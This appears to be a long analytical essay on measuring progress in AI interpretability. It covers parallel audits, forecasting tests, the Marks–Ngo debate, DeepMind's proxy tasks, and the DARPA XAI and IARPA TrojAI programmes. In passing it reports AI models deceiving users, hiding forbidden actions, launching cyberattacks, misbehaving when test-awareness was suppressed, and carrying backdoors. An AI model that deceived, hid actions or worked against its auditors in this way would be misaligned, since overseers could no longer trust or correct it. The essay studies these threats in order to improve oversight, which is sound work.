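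Putting outside assessors inside a company solves only part of the problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

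Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers would know that evidence was missing, but they still couldn't judge that evidence themselves.

People may choose tools more for convenience than for accuracy. An NLA produces ordinary sentences that a busy auditor can read at once, while reading a circuit diagram takes expertise. But NLA descriptions sometimes include false details, and Orgad and colleagues stress that an explanation can be understandable or faithful to the model without being both. A good method may also go unused because it requires specialised software and knowledge of a model's internals.

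Fashion has a similar effect. The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's disputed work on neurons. That interest could lead to a large investment long before anyone settles the dispute. If other companies then bought similar tools to keep up, adoption would rise several times without new evidence that the tools helped.

Developers often have good reasons to adopt a tool before anyone has proved its benefit. A probe that takes little compute and raises few false alarms may be worth running even if it has only a small chance of preventing a disaster. A developer's decision to run it therefore doesn't prove that it works. Adoption would be even weaker evidence if funders rewarded mentions of interpretability in system cards, because a developer could easily add a section of results without letting them affect the release decision.

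### Measuring the benefit

Parallel audits would provide much better evidence. Before a release, a developer could have two teams look for problems in the same model, one using interpretability tools and the other doing more behavioural testing. Both teams would have the same hours and budget, because otherwise the comparison might only show that spending more money finds more problems. The teams would work separately, and reviewers who did not know which team had reported a problem would decide whether it was real.

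The developer would then compare each team's confirmed problems, weighted by severity, its false alarms, and the time it took. The teams should swap roles at the next release, so that the more skilled one does not always have the tools. If the tools made no difference and there were no ties, the team with the tools would have a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of doing better at five releases in a row. A company that releases several models a year could therefore learn something useful within a year or two, although five wins would not show how large the benefit was.

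Unlike an auditing game, such a comparison has no list of correct answers. Researchers can still estimate how much both teams missed by using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. If one team finds a problems, the other finds b, and c of these are the same, the total number is roughly

N ≈ (a × b) ÷ c

If the teams find 12 and 8 problems, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 16. Together they found 14, so about two remain. The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the problems the first team found than any others. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious problems and miss the well-hidden ones, so the true number is probably higher. Deliberate deception would be the hardest problem to count this way.

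An easier test would measure whether interpretability changes decisions. The people responsible for a release could record their decision, and their confidence in it, after seeing only the behavioural evidence. They would then read the interpretability results and record any change. For Sonnet 4.5, this would have shown whether the 8% figure changed anyone's view of the release. The test would not show whether a changed decision was better, so the developer would also need to track which problems appeared later and whether either kind of evidence had pointed to them.

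Deployed probes are easier to study because they handle so many requests. A developer could run a probe and an ordinary text classifier on the same traffic, set both to the same false alarm rate, and have people label a random sample of requests, including some that neither detector flagged. Suppose the sample contains 100 harmful requests. The classifier catches 85, the probe catches 90, and both catch 80 of the same requests. A developer who already has the classifier would then catch 10 more harmful requests by adding the probe, although an evaluation of the probe alone would show 90 catches.

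## Whether interpretability predicts what models will do

A developer who deploys a probe needs it to work on future requests. Auditors and regulators likewise want to know what a model will do after its release. One indicator of progress is therefore whether people who have studied a model's internals can predict its behaviour better than people who have only seen its outputs.

Prediction is a demanding test because several explanations can fit the same known behaviour. Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 requests about building bombs and answers 50 harmless ones. One researcher thinks it recognises danger, and another thinks it refuses anything containing the word "bomb". Both explanations fit all 100 cases, and more requests of the same kind would not show who is right. A question about bath bombs would, because the chatbot should answer it if the first researcher is right and refuse it if the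 second is.

*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, warns that checking an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing on new data where the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", and notes that this requires findings to hold on unfamiliar inputs. In an encouraging early sign, features learned only from text also responded to images of the same things.

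The timing of a prediction also matters, because someone who has seen the result can usually adjust the explanation to fit it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, sets numerical pass marks before the analysis. A claim that misses its mark counts as a failure, and the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. Three of that project's most useful results came from such failures.

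### Three standards for explanations

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on unfamiliar data, which requires more than rerunning the same code. It is predictive if it specifies what the model should do in untested conditions.

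They illustrate this with a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose a neuron is active whenever the system chooses the masculine form, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would make the system biased, or men, which would not. Both readings fit the training data, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence in which the doctor is a woman.

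Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four families meets all three standards. A concept bottleneck model bases its decisions on concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. "Attention" refers to explanations based on which parts of the input a model draws on.

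Lee and colleagues based their ratings on argument rather than measurement. They cite experiments relevant to some of the ratings, but give no scoring procedure or threshold for a "yes". Their "no" for the reproducibility of SAEs is the best supported, because training an SAE with a different random seed changes many of its features. Their "no" for the predictiveness of attention is hard to defend, because attention patterns led to one of the field's clearest successful predictions.

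### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to decide whether strings of brackets were valid. The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, while ")(" satisfies only the counting rule.

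The researchers left strings like ")(" out of the training data. Every model learned to classify the kinds of strings it was trained on with at least 99% accuracy, so its behaviour on them was almost no evidence of which rule it would apply to strings like ")(".

The researchers then looked for attention heads that distinguished between positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones and other positions. They expected a model with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed it. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the test missed them.

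The presence of the head predicted the rule better than the training settings did only when the test models had an unfamiliar combination of settings. When the researchers split the models at random into fitting and testing groups, the head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85, while a forecaster who knew only the training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. When the test models had a combination of settings that the forecaster had never seen, the settings scored 0.54, close to guessing, and the head scored 0.73. The 0.73 is rough because only six combinations contained models of both kinds.

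The team also tested 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions, and a similar attention pattern predicted which rule each model used with an AUROC of 0.76. The paper does not mention fixing any of these predictions in advance, although the researchers scored them on held-out models.

### Predicting wrong answers

Most developers have one model and want to know when it will fail. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would still answer a question correctly after they changed an irrelevant detail. In one of their five tasks, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell between two limits, and the researchers replaced the dollar sign with another currency's.

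Earlier research had identified where the model stores the intermediate results it needs for this task. To check the model's answer to a new question, the team copied the stored result from that question into other questions the model had answered correctly. If the answers to those questions changed as expected from the known algorithm, the model had probably used that algorithm on the new question too, and its answer was probably right.

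With the unfamiliar currency, this check separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86. The model's own confidence in its answer and an ordinary probe both scored 0.63. The check scored highest on eight of the ten altered tasks. Its lead was smaller on multiple-choice questions with distracting text added, where it scored 0.81 and confidence scored 0.77. Researchers know much less about how models answer such varied questions, so they had less of a known mechanism to check.

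Neither method was better overall on unaltered questions. The ordinary probe did better on three of the five tasks, including the price task, where it scored 0.96 to the check's 0.91. On the Mary-and-John task, the check was almost perfect and the probe scored 0.82. The probe has a practical advantage because it needs only the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model writes anything. The check needs the model's answer, so it can only stop people from relying on a bad one. The team tuned each method on familiar questions before testing it on altered ones, which gives some protection against fitting the method to the test.

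Researchers can also use an explanation to predict an input that will make a model fail. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues inferred a weakness from a model's attention patterns on a counting task and designed a "visual illusion" to exploit it. This kind of prediction is closer to what an auditor needs than a general score, though a funder would also want to know how many such attempts failed.

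### Correct predictions without understanding

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal what it will do. The bracket models are a counterexample. Their attention heads were mainly of two types, and both types predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule. When Li's team disabled the attention patterns, models with one type followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with the other type followed it more often. The second type had therefore been a reliable sign that a model would follow the rule, even though those heads made it do so less often.

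The two results are compatible, because a symptom can identify a disease without causing it, as long as the two keep occurring together. In the bracket models, that link was already weakening on unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the heads of the second type switched to attending to the opposite positions. Huang's team was predicting failures under the same kind of shift to unfamiliar inputs, which is likely to break a link that holds only by coincidence.

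A correlation may be enough for monitoring a model if someone keeps checking that it holds, but it isn't enough for repairing one. A developer who saw that these heads correlated with the nesting rule, and strengthened them to encourage it, could have made the models worse.

### Comparing with a forecaster who sees only behaviour

A prediction from internals is useful only if it beats one that anyone could have made without them. The designers of *Pando* built this comparison into their benchmark of models with secret rules. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, some of which explained their decisions truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that agents predicted correctly:

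| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation after "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It helped most when the model's own explanation was missing or false, the situation that worries auditors. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The SAE output showed what was in the input but not which parts the secret rule used.

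When a model explains itself truthfully, a tool has little to add. The researchers prove that, for an ideal forecaster,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

where I is the information that the tool's output provides about the new decision beyond the examples and the explanation. If I is zero, even a perfect reading of the tool can't help.

However, a simple program achieved much of relevance patching's advantage without looking inside the models. It generated decision rules that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with misleading ones, where relevance patching scored 78.7%. The program had an unfair advantage because it was designed around the form of the secret rules, but an auditor who made a good guess about the form of a model's rule would have a similar advantage.

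Methods that forecast from behaviour alone are also improving. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a small forecaster on a model's written reasoning and answers. The forecaster predicts how likely the model is to repeat an answer and which parts of the prompt caused that answer. It was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. An interpretability tool could therefore predict better than a general chatbot and still be less accurate than a forecaster like this one. On natural behaviours, interpretability tools have done badly even in the easier comparison with a general chatbot. In the experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, three such tools did not help agents predict the effects of editing a prompt.

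### Predictions fixed in advance

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) is the most thorough recent example of setting predictions in advance. The researchers studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but gets everything else right. In each of five open models, they identified the layers that write the sign. They also identified a direction in the activations that represents "minus". Subtracting this direction should turn minus signs into plus signs.

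The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and set the pass marks. They then publicly preregistered their predictions and tested them on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed. One of the 23 was that Phi-4, the model whose sign-writing layers were easiest to locate, would be the hardest to steer. Subtracting the direction changed only about 4% of Phi-4's wrong minus signs, compared with 13 of 14 for Llama 3.3 70B on one of the two tasks. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 across all the models.

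The frozen record makes these results more credible than an explanation written afterwards. But the score of 23 out of 29 doesn't measure skill, because nobody else forecast the same outcomes and we can't tell how many were easy to predict. Most of the forecasts were also about what would happen when researchers altered a model, rather than what an unaltered model would do on a new problem.

The explanation for Phi-4 is weaker than the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that steering works on layers that always push towards minus and fails on layers that amplify whichever sign earlier layers have computed. But by their own analysis, Llama's key layer only amplifies, and Llama was among the easiest models to steer. They propose testing the distinction on new models, which would show whether it predicts where steering works.

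Recording predictions in advance also exposes mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) predicted how well steering would make six models perform 12 simple tasks. Nadaf expected 35–55% accuracy at putting verbs in the past tense, but the result was 82–98%. Nadaf also expected steering to almost never work for capitalising words, but accuracy reached 41–87% in four of the six models.

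Nadaf had also expected to find tasks where the logit lens could read the right answer inside the model but steering failed. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this pattern. In 10 others, steering worked although the lens could not read the answer. These forecasts came from a theory about types of task, not from measurements of the models' internals, so their failure is evidence against the theory but little evidence about whether internals can support good forecasts.

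*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) also registers predictions, in this case about which rules a model will keep as its training continues. Its public ledger lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score because of a faulty measurement. A prediction listed as impossible to score can never be changed to a pass. The ledger includes a failed prediction from a pilot study and four that passed in the main experiment. The study also reserves three new, unexamined training runs for a later replication.

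### Scoring the forecasts

Asking for probabilities gives more information than a pass mark, which doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a large one. A funder can then use the Brier score, as the Center for Open Science did for its replication forecasts. The score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a model will refuse a request scores 0.04 if it refuses and 0.64 if it complies.

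To measure what an explanation adds, a funder could give two forecasters the same record of a model's behaviour and give only one of them the explanation. Then

gain = 1 − (score with the explanation ÷ score from behaviour alone)

If the forecaster with the explanation scores 0.15 and the other scores 0.20, the gain is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 25%.

A low score means little without this comparison. If a model behaves deceptively in 2% of conversations, a forecaster who answers "2%" every time gets an excellent score of about 0.02 (0.02 × 0.98) without distinguishing the deceptive conversations from the rest.

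The *Pando* results show why forecasters should state probabilities. An agent that answers only yes or no is in effect claiming 100% certainty, so its Brier score equals its error rate. With no tool and no explanation, that is 0.25, the same score as always saying 50%. If the agents had instead stated confidence equal to their average accuracy, they would have scored 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188 without a tool and 0.797 × 0.203 = 0.162 with relevance patching, which would have lowered the score by about 14%.

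A funder also needs enough forecasts. Suppose the two forecasters differ by an average of 0.05 over 100 inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across inputs. The standard error is 0.25 ÷ √100 = 0.025, so the true difference could be from almost zero to 0.10.

Researchers can make their record look better by choosing what to predict. In *Pando*, when the secret rule used a single field, agents were right 94% of the time without any tool, and relevance patching added two percentage points. It added 6.5 points when the rule used two fields, and less than four points when the rule used four fields and nearly all agents were close to chance. The measured benefit of a tool therefore depends on how difficult the questions are. Someone other than the tool's developers should choose the inputs, preferably ones on which the behaviour-only forecaster is unsure, and every forecast should count towards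 the score.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

People also make forecasts about the field itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the best-known deadline in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he wrote that the company had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The headline on Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, overstated this goal, since a tool can detect a problem without decoding the model.

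The essay also makes a more cautious forecast: Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 date was therefore a target for the company, not what he thought most likely, and missing it would not refute the longer forecast.

Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems", or say whether "by 2027" means the start or end of the year. The essay describes the long-run aim as a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of issues, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. A developer could test the goal fairly by recording what its interpretability tools flag before each release, then listing every serious problem that anyone finds by any method over the next six months. To meet the goal, the tools would need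 to have flagged more than half of these problems with few false alarms.

Even that test needs a fair number of problems. If the tools flagged 11 out of 20, their true detection rate could easily be below half. They would need to flag 15 for luck to be an unlikely explanation, since tools that detect exactly half of all problems would flag 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that Anthropic has met the goal. Anthropic wrote in a 19 October update to its safety roadmap that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses whether its models are aligned. That is real progress in adoption, but the statement gives no detection rate. The published rates come from auditing games with planted flaws, and they have varied widely between tests.

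Anthropic has set other goals that are much easier to judge. *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and changed targets, includes one from February 2026 for testing its own defences against misuse. By 1 January 2027, the company aimed to produce more substantial findings than those from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for successful jailbreaks. Anthropic says its new system matched or beat the best outside submission in all 24 comparisons. The company itself declared the goal complete in October, but outsiders at least know what it was comparing.

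Funders could ask researchers for interpretability forecasts that are easy to judge, such as the probability that, by the end of 2027, an agent with a tool that reads activations will find more planted flaws in a new set of models than an agent with the best tool that doesn't read them. One such question would reveal little about a forecaster, but funders could use the Brier scores from 50 of them to judge whose expectations about the field deserve weight.

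## Whether research should be steered by numbers

A funder who has collected auditing scores, replication rates and forecasts still has to decide how much weight to give them when choosing what research to fund. Researchers disagree about this, partly because using numbers to choose projects also changes which projects people propose.

### Marks and Ngo on a shared metric

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks of Anthropic argues that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise an AI agent's success rate on a standard set of auditing games. Other branches of machine learning already work this way. For example, people who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for a given amount of training. They could probably find ways to cheat, but Marks observes that this matters little in practice.

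Marks thinks alignment research suffers from having no such number. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which research directions are working. A few leaders end up guiding the field, although they may be wrong and sometimes disagree. Teams get little feedback on a project until they publish the paper and others react to it.

One of Marks's examples is fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's activations to see whether the model reveals something it normally wouldn't. The inventors of fuzzing and similar techniques each tested their method differently, so their results can't be compared. Marks would give every technique to the same auditing agent and see which raised its success rate. Marks expects a good result would probably persuade colleagues at Anthropic to use the technique in audits before a release.

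Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms, because the greatest advances introduce new concepts that a score designed around the old ones can't measure. He imagines someone telling Einstein to stop thinking about riding on light beams and pick a metric for physics theories instead. He also thinks alignment is a problem in large part because machine learning researchers made models more capable by raising scores, without developing deep explanations of how the models think.

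Ngo regards most of the drawbacks on Marks's list as signs of a healthy young field. In Ngo's view, newcomers should be unsure what to work on because the subject is confusing, and people who disagree about which approach is most promising will try different ones. Good researchers judge their work by whether it predicts reality, so they don't need to wait for their peers' approval.

Marks answered that a number can test understanding. Physicists showed in 1945 that their insights about the atom were real by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Ngo replied that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Anyone who could have listed the biological puzzles that evolution would explain would already have been close to the theory.

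By the end, Marks and Ngo agreed on more than their opening comments suggest. Both think bad metrics are worse than none, and Marks adds that the same is true of badly chosen concrete problems. Marks accepts that researchers sometimes learn which problem an insight solves only after they have the insight. Ngo is happy for researchers to keep a list of unsolved problems and thinks some people should do engineering.

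Ngo and Marks still disagree about whether anyone knows enough to design a good metric for alignment. Ngo thinks any metric designed now will be bad because of the nature of the problem. Marks thinks the success rate of auditing agents is the right kind of metric and could become a good one once researchers have built better tests. Marks also objects that Ngo's arguments would count equally against any concrete problem, with or without a number, and include nothing specific about auditing games.

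That complaint is fair, but other people in the discussion did raise specific problems. One wrote that even an audit that found every planted flaw would be weak evidence that a new model was safe, since a model working against its auditors would exploit whatever they had overlooked. Another pointed out that current models are poor at keeping secrets, so talking to them works well in tests but may stop working on the more capable models that matter most. Researchers could therefore raise their scores by improving methods that fail on those models.

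A third commenter expected each tool to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model organism. If so, most of the value would come from building models on which every existing tool fails, and a rise from 50% to 60% would mean little. AuditBench later partly supported this, as agents found certain behaviours in nearly every run and others in almost none. Marks agreed that building the models is the hard part, but took intermediate scores more seriously.

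Good tests also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the model with the hidden objective took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, and that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, a set of 20 would take 30 to 60 months, and researchers would have to replace the models as AI changed. A funder who wants to steer research by this number would have to pay for the measuring as well as the research.

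Ngo's advice to trust reality over one's peers works best where results are easy to check. As another commenter argued, if few people can verify a claim about alignment, everyone else has to rely on those few, which is the deference that Marks wants to reduce. An imperfect test that anyone can run may be better than this deference, as long as people remember what the test leaves out.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

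In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a looser way of using measurements. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to begin with a "North Star", a goal that would help the development of very capable AI go well, and then choose a proxy task they can try on today's models to check whether they are getting closer. A companion post gives the example of a "science of misalignment", which would let researchers rigorously determine why a model took a harmful action.

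The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would make researchers believe they were closer to the goal. Reconstruction error failed this test. After six months of work on SAEs, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation. It learned far more from practical tasks, including the one where ordinary probes outperformed SAEs.

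Different projects can use different proxy tasks, including tests of understanding as well as benchmarks. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives users could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. DeepMind's approach is therefore closer to Ngo's than it first appears, since Ngo also thinks a science should be judged by whether it makes powerful new predictions.

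DeepMind's team warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks as well. In its favourite example, the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when someone is testing them, and the proxy task is to suppress a current model's awareness of tests. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more. But the direction that the researchers subtracted might have included concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering could have caused bad actions that the model would never otherwise have taken. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check for it, which they would have little reason to do if their funding depended on exposing misbehaviour.

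To guard against drift, the team advises researchers to check regularly whether progress on the proxy could stop reflecting progress towards the goal, and to change the proxy when it does. This is sensible, but the same people still choose the task, attempt it and decide whether it counts. In exploratory projects, the team allows researchers to choose the proxy task after making their discovery. Suppose a worthless finding has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one task. A researcher who tries ten unrelated tasks then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one apparent success. A funder could reduce this risk by having someone else choose a second task.

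In the comments on DeepMind's post, Ngo objected to the planning that comes before any measurement. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and Ngo doubts they would have made their discoveries if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Ngo also worries that goals will drift, so that a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could become one to produce evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders. One reply, which like Ngo's objection included no data, was that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can reduce the risk should favour them.

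*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes a different objection, which is that researchers now judge methods that look inside a model against simpler methods that take fewer resources. The projects that survive will be the ones that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. That is the right outcome for a funder who wants a working monitor. The objection is more serious if future safety depends on understanding that has no practical use yet. A funder who believes this could set aside money for such work and judge it by its predictions, rather than by whether it takes more resources than probes.

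### The case for curiosity

David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University, responded at a NeurIPS workshop to DeepMind's proposal. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares mechanistic interpretability today to a 17th-century transformation in the glassworks of Murano, near Venice.

It is hard to foresee what a line of work will be good for. Craftsmen on Murano were making very clear glass for fine tableware in the 15th century, long before anyone built a telescope. If a patron had paid them only for progress in astronomy, they would have had no reason to make it.

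The value of research is spread unevenly across projects, which is an argument for curiosity even without the romantic stories. Suppose each focused project produces 2 units of value. Each curiosity-driven project has a 1% chance of a breakthrough worth 500 units and otherwise produces nothing, so it is worth 5 units on average. A funder who pays for 20 curiosity-driven projects has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no results. If the funder then cuts whatever has no results, they will probably cut the curiosity-driven programme, even though it is worth more on average.

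Judging research by tests also favours questions that people already know how to ask. Geva and colleagues recommended no action in their 2021 research, but it later helped others edit facts inside models. Imposing a proxy task at the start might have ended that research.

However, a funder can't simply trust curiosity. If the breakthrough were worth 100 units instead of 500, the average curiosity-driven project would be worth 1 unit, half as much as a focused one. The funder would still have an 82% chance of seeing nothing after 20 projects, so it couldn't tell from that result whether a breakthrough would be worth 100 units or 500. The choice depends on a guess about how large and how likely the breakthroughs are, and people who enjoy exploratory work may guess too high.

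DeepMind's team accepts much of this. It says that basic science may well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team thinks curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. It suggests that the next researcher to choose a project explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm the insight. A researcher who finds no such task can extend the period once.

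Two weeks would be far too short for many of the discoveries defenders of curiosity have in mind, though DeepMind's team says to allow more time where experiments are slow. The team also describes an exception to its advice, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 study. That group mostly follows its curiosity until it understands what a model is doing, and uses objective tasks only as a final check. DeepMind's team considers the group unusually successful, but doesn't expect most researchers to be able to work this way. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about when to test an idea and whom to trust without a test, and less about whether to test it at all.

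None of these calculations include the risk that curiosity-driven research will make AI more powerful. As one commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out, curiosity drove much of the research that made AI powerful. A funder concerned with safety can't assume that an interesting discovery about how models work will mainly help the people trying to control them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, including research on how models think and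 how training generalises.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a worse way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read activations become more important.

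Another reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that someone has to explain. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into finding out what the model was "thinking" in such cases and what prompted it to act. The company also wants to be able to explain the causes to the public.

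These reasons mostly show that interpretability has become more urgent, which doesn't mean that its tools have improved. A team would probably move to urgent work either way, so the move is weak evidence of progress. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the team would change its priorities if its tools had become good enough, and a 70% chance if they had not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the tools were good enough should raise that estimate only to about 53% after seeing the team change its priorities.

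A funder can learn more about progress from DeepMind's reasons. Its team, one of the largest in the field, reported slow progress towards understanding networks and better progress towards usefulness. It said it was disappointed with the results of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's, and that a nearly complete account of a network still seemed far out of reach. It also said that partial understanding had become useful and that newer models offered more interesting behaviour to study.

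A funder also shouldn't count the two announcements as independent endorsements of the pragmatic approach. DeepMind's post used the work of Lindsey's group as its main example, and Lindsey, Marks and Bau commented on a draft. Both teams also work for companies that need help with their next model, while a university group may be better placed to pursue questions that take ten years.

Lindsey's point about written reasoning also affects how to read benchmark results. Suppose a monitor that reads activations catches 60% of bad actions every year, while one that reads the model's written reasoning catches 80% in the first year and 50% in the second. The activation monitor is now the better of the two, although it hasn't improved. A funder should therefore track an interpretability tool's detection rate as well as its lead over other methods.

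### Two programmes with measures set by the funder

Two US government agencies have tried steering this kind of research with their own measures. DARPA ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 to develop systems that could explain their decisions to users, such as an analyst searching through video or an operator directing an autonomous vehicle.

DARPA's programme measured whether users were satisfied with an explanation, could predict what the system would do, did their own task better, and trusted the system only when they should. The research teams ran user studies with thousands of participants. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues, who included managers of the programme, reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most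 useful when the AI was wrong. Explanations that took effort to understand could make performance worse.

These results show the value of measuring more than one thing. If DARPA had asked only about satisfaction, it could have concluded that explanations nearly always help. But the teams built different systems for different tasks, so their results do not combine into a single measure of progress over the four years. The measures also concerned people working with an AI system, so they provide little evidence about whether an auditor could find a flaw that a model was hiding.

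TrojAI, a programme from the intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA, came much closer to what Marks proposes. It concerned backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. A small sticker on a stop sign, for example, might make an image classifier read it as a speed limit. The government's testers trained large numbers of models, put backdoors in about half of them, and kept the test models hidden from the research teams. Each team submitted a program that examined a model and gave a probability q that it had a backdoor. The score for each model was

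loss = −ln(q) if the model had a backdoor, and −ln(1 − q) if it did not

Lower scores are better. A program that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target was about half of that. A program that assigns only a 1% chance of a backdoor to a model that has one scores 4.6, so the rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Teams met the target in several of the early rounds, which used image classifiers, and later rounds moved to language models and other systems. IARPA's final report describes two main kinds of detector. One learns from many example models how a backdoor changes the weights, and the other searches for an input that acts as a trigger. The search can raise false alarms because ordinary models sometimes have "natural" triggers that nobody planted.

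Keeping the test models secret prevented teams from tuning their programs to the answers, and few interpretability benchmarks are as strict about this. But the teams knew what kind of flaw to expect, and they had many labelled models to practise on. A company auditing its newest model has only a few versions of it and doesn't know which have a hidden flaw. A detector that learned from hundreds of small models could therefore do very well in TrojAI but be unusable in that audit. There is little public evidence that developers of the largest models rely on such detectors before a release.

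TrojAI supports Marks's claim that a shared number can organise research and show which methods work. It also supports Ngo's worry, because methods that depended on how the contest supplied its models scored well. IARPA could change the flaws and the types of model between rounds, but a detector that did well in each round still needed new examples to learn from.

### How current funders choose

The main funders of interpretability research rely mostly on expert judgement. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million in a 2025 call for technical AI safety research. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and staff invited the promising ones to submit a full proposal. The call's 21 research areas included monitoring activations and building better benchmarks for interpretability, so the funder was paying for new measures as well as for research that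 existing measures might favour.

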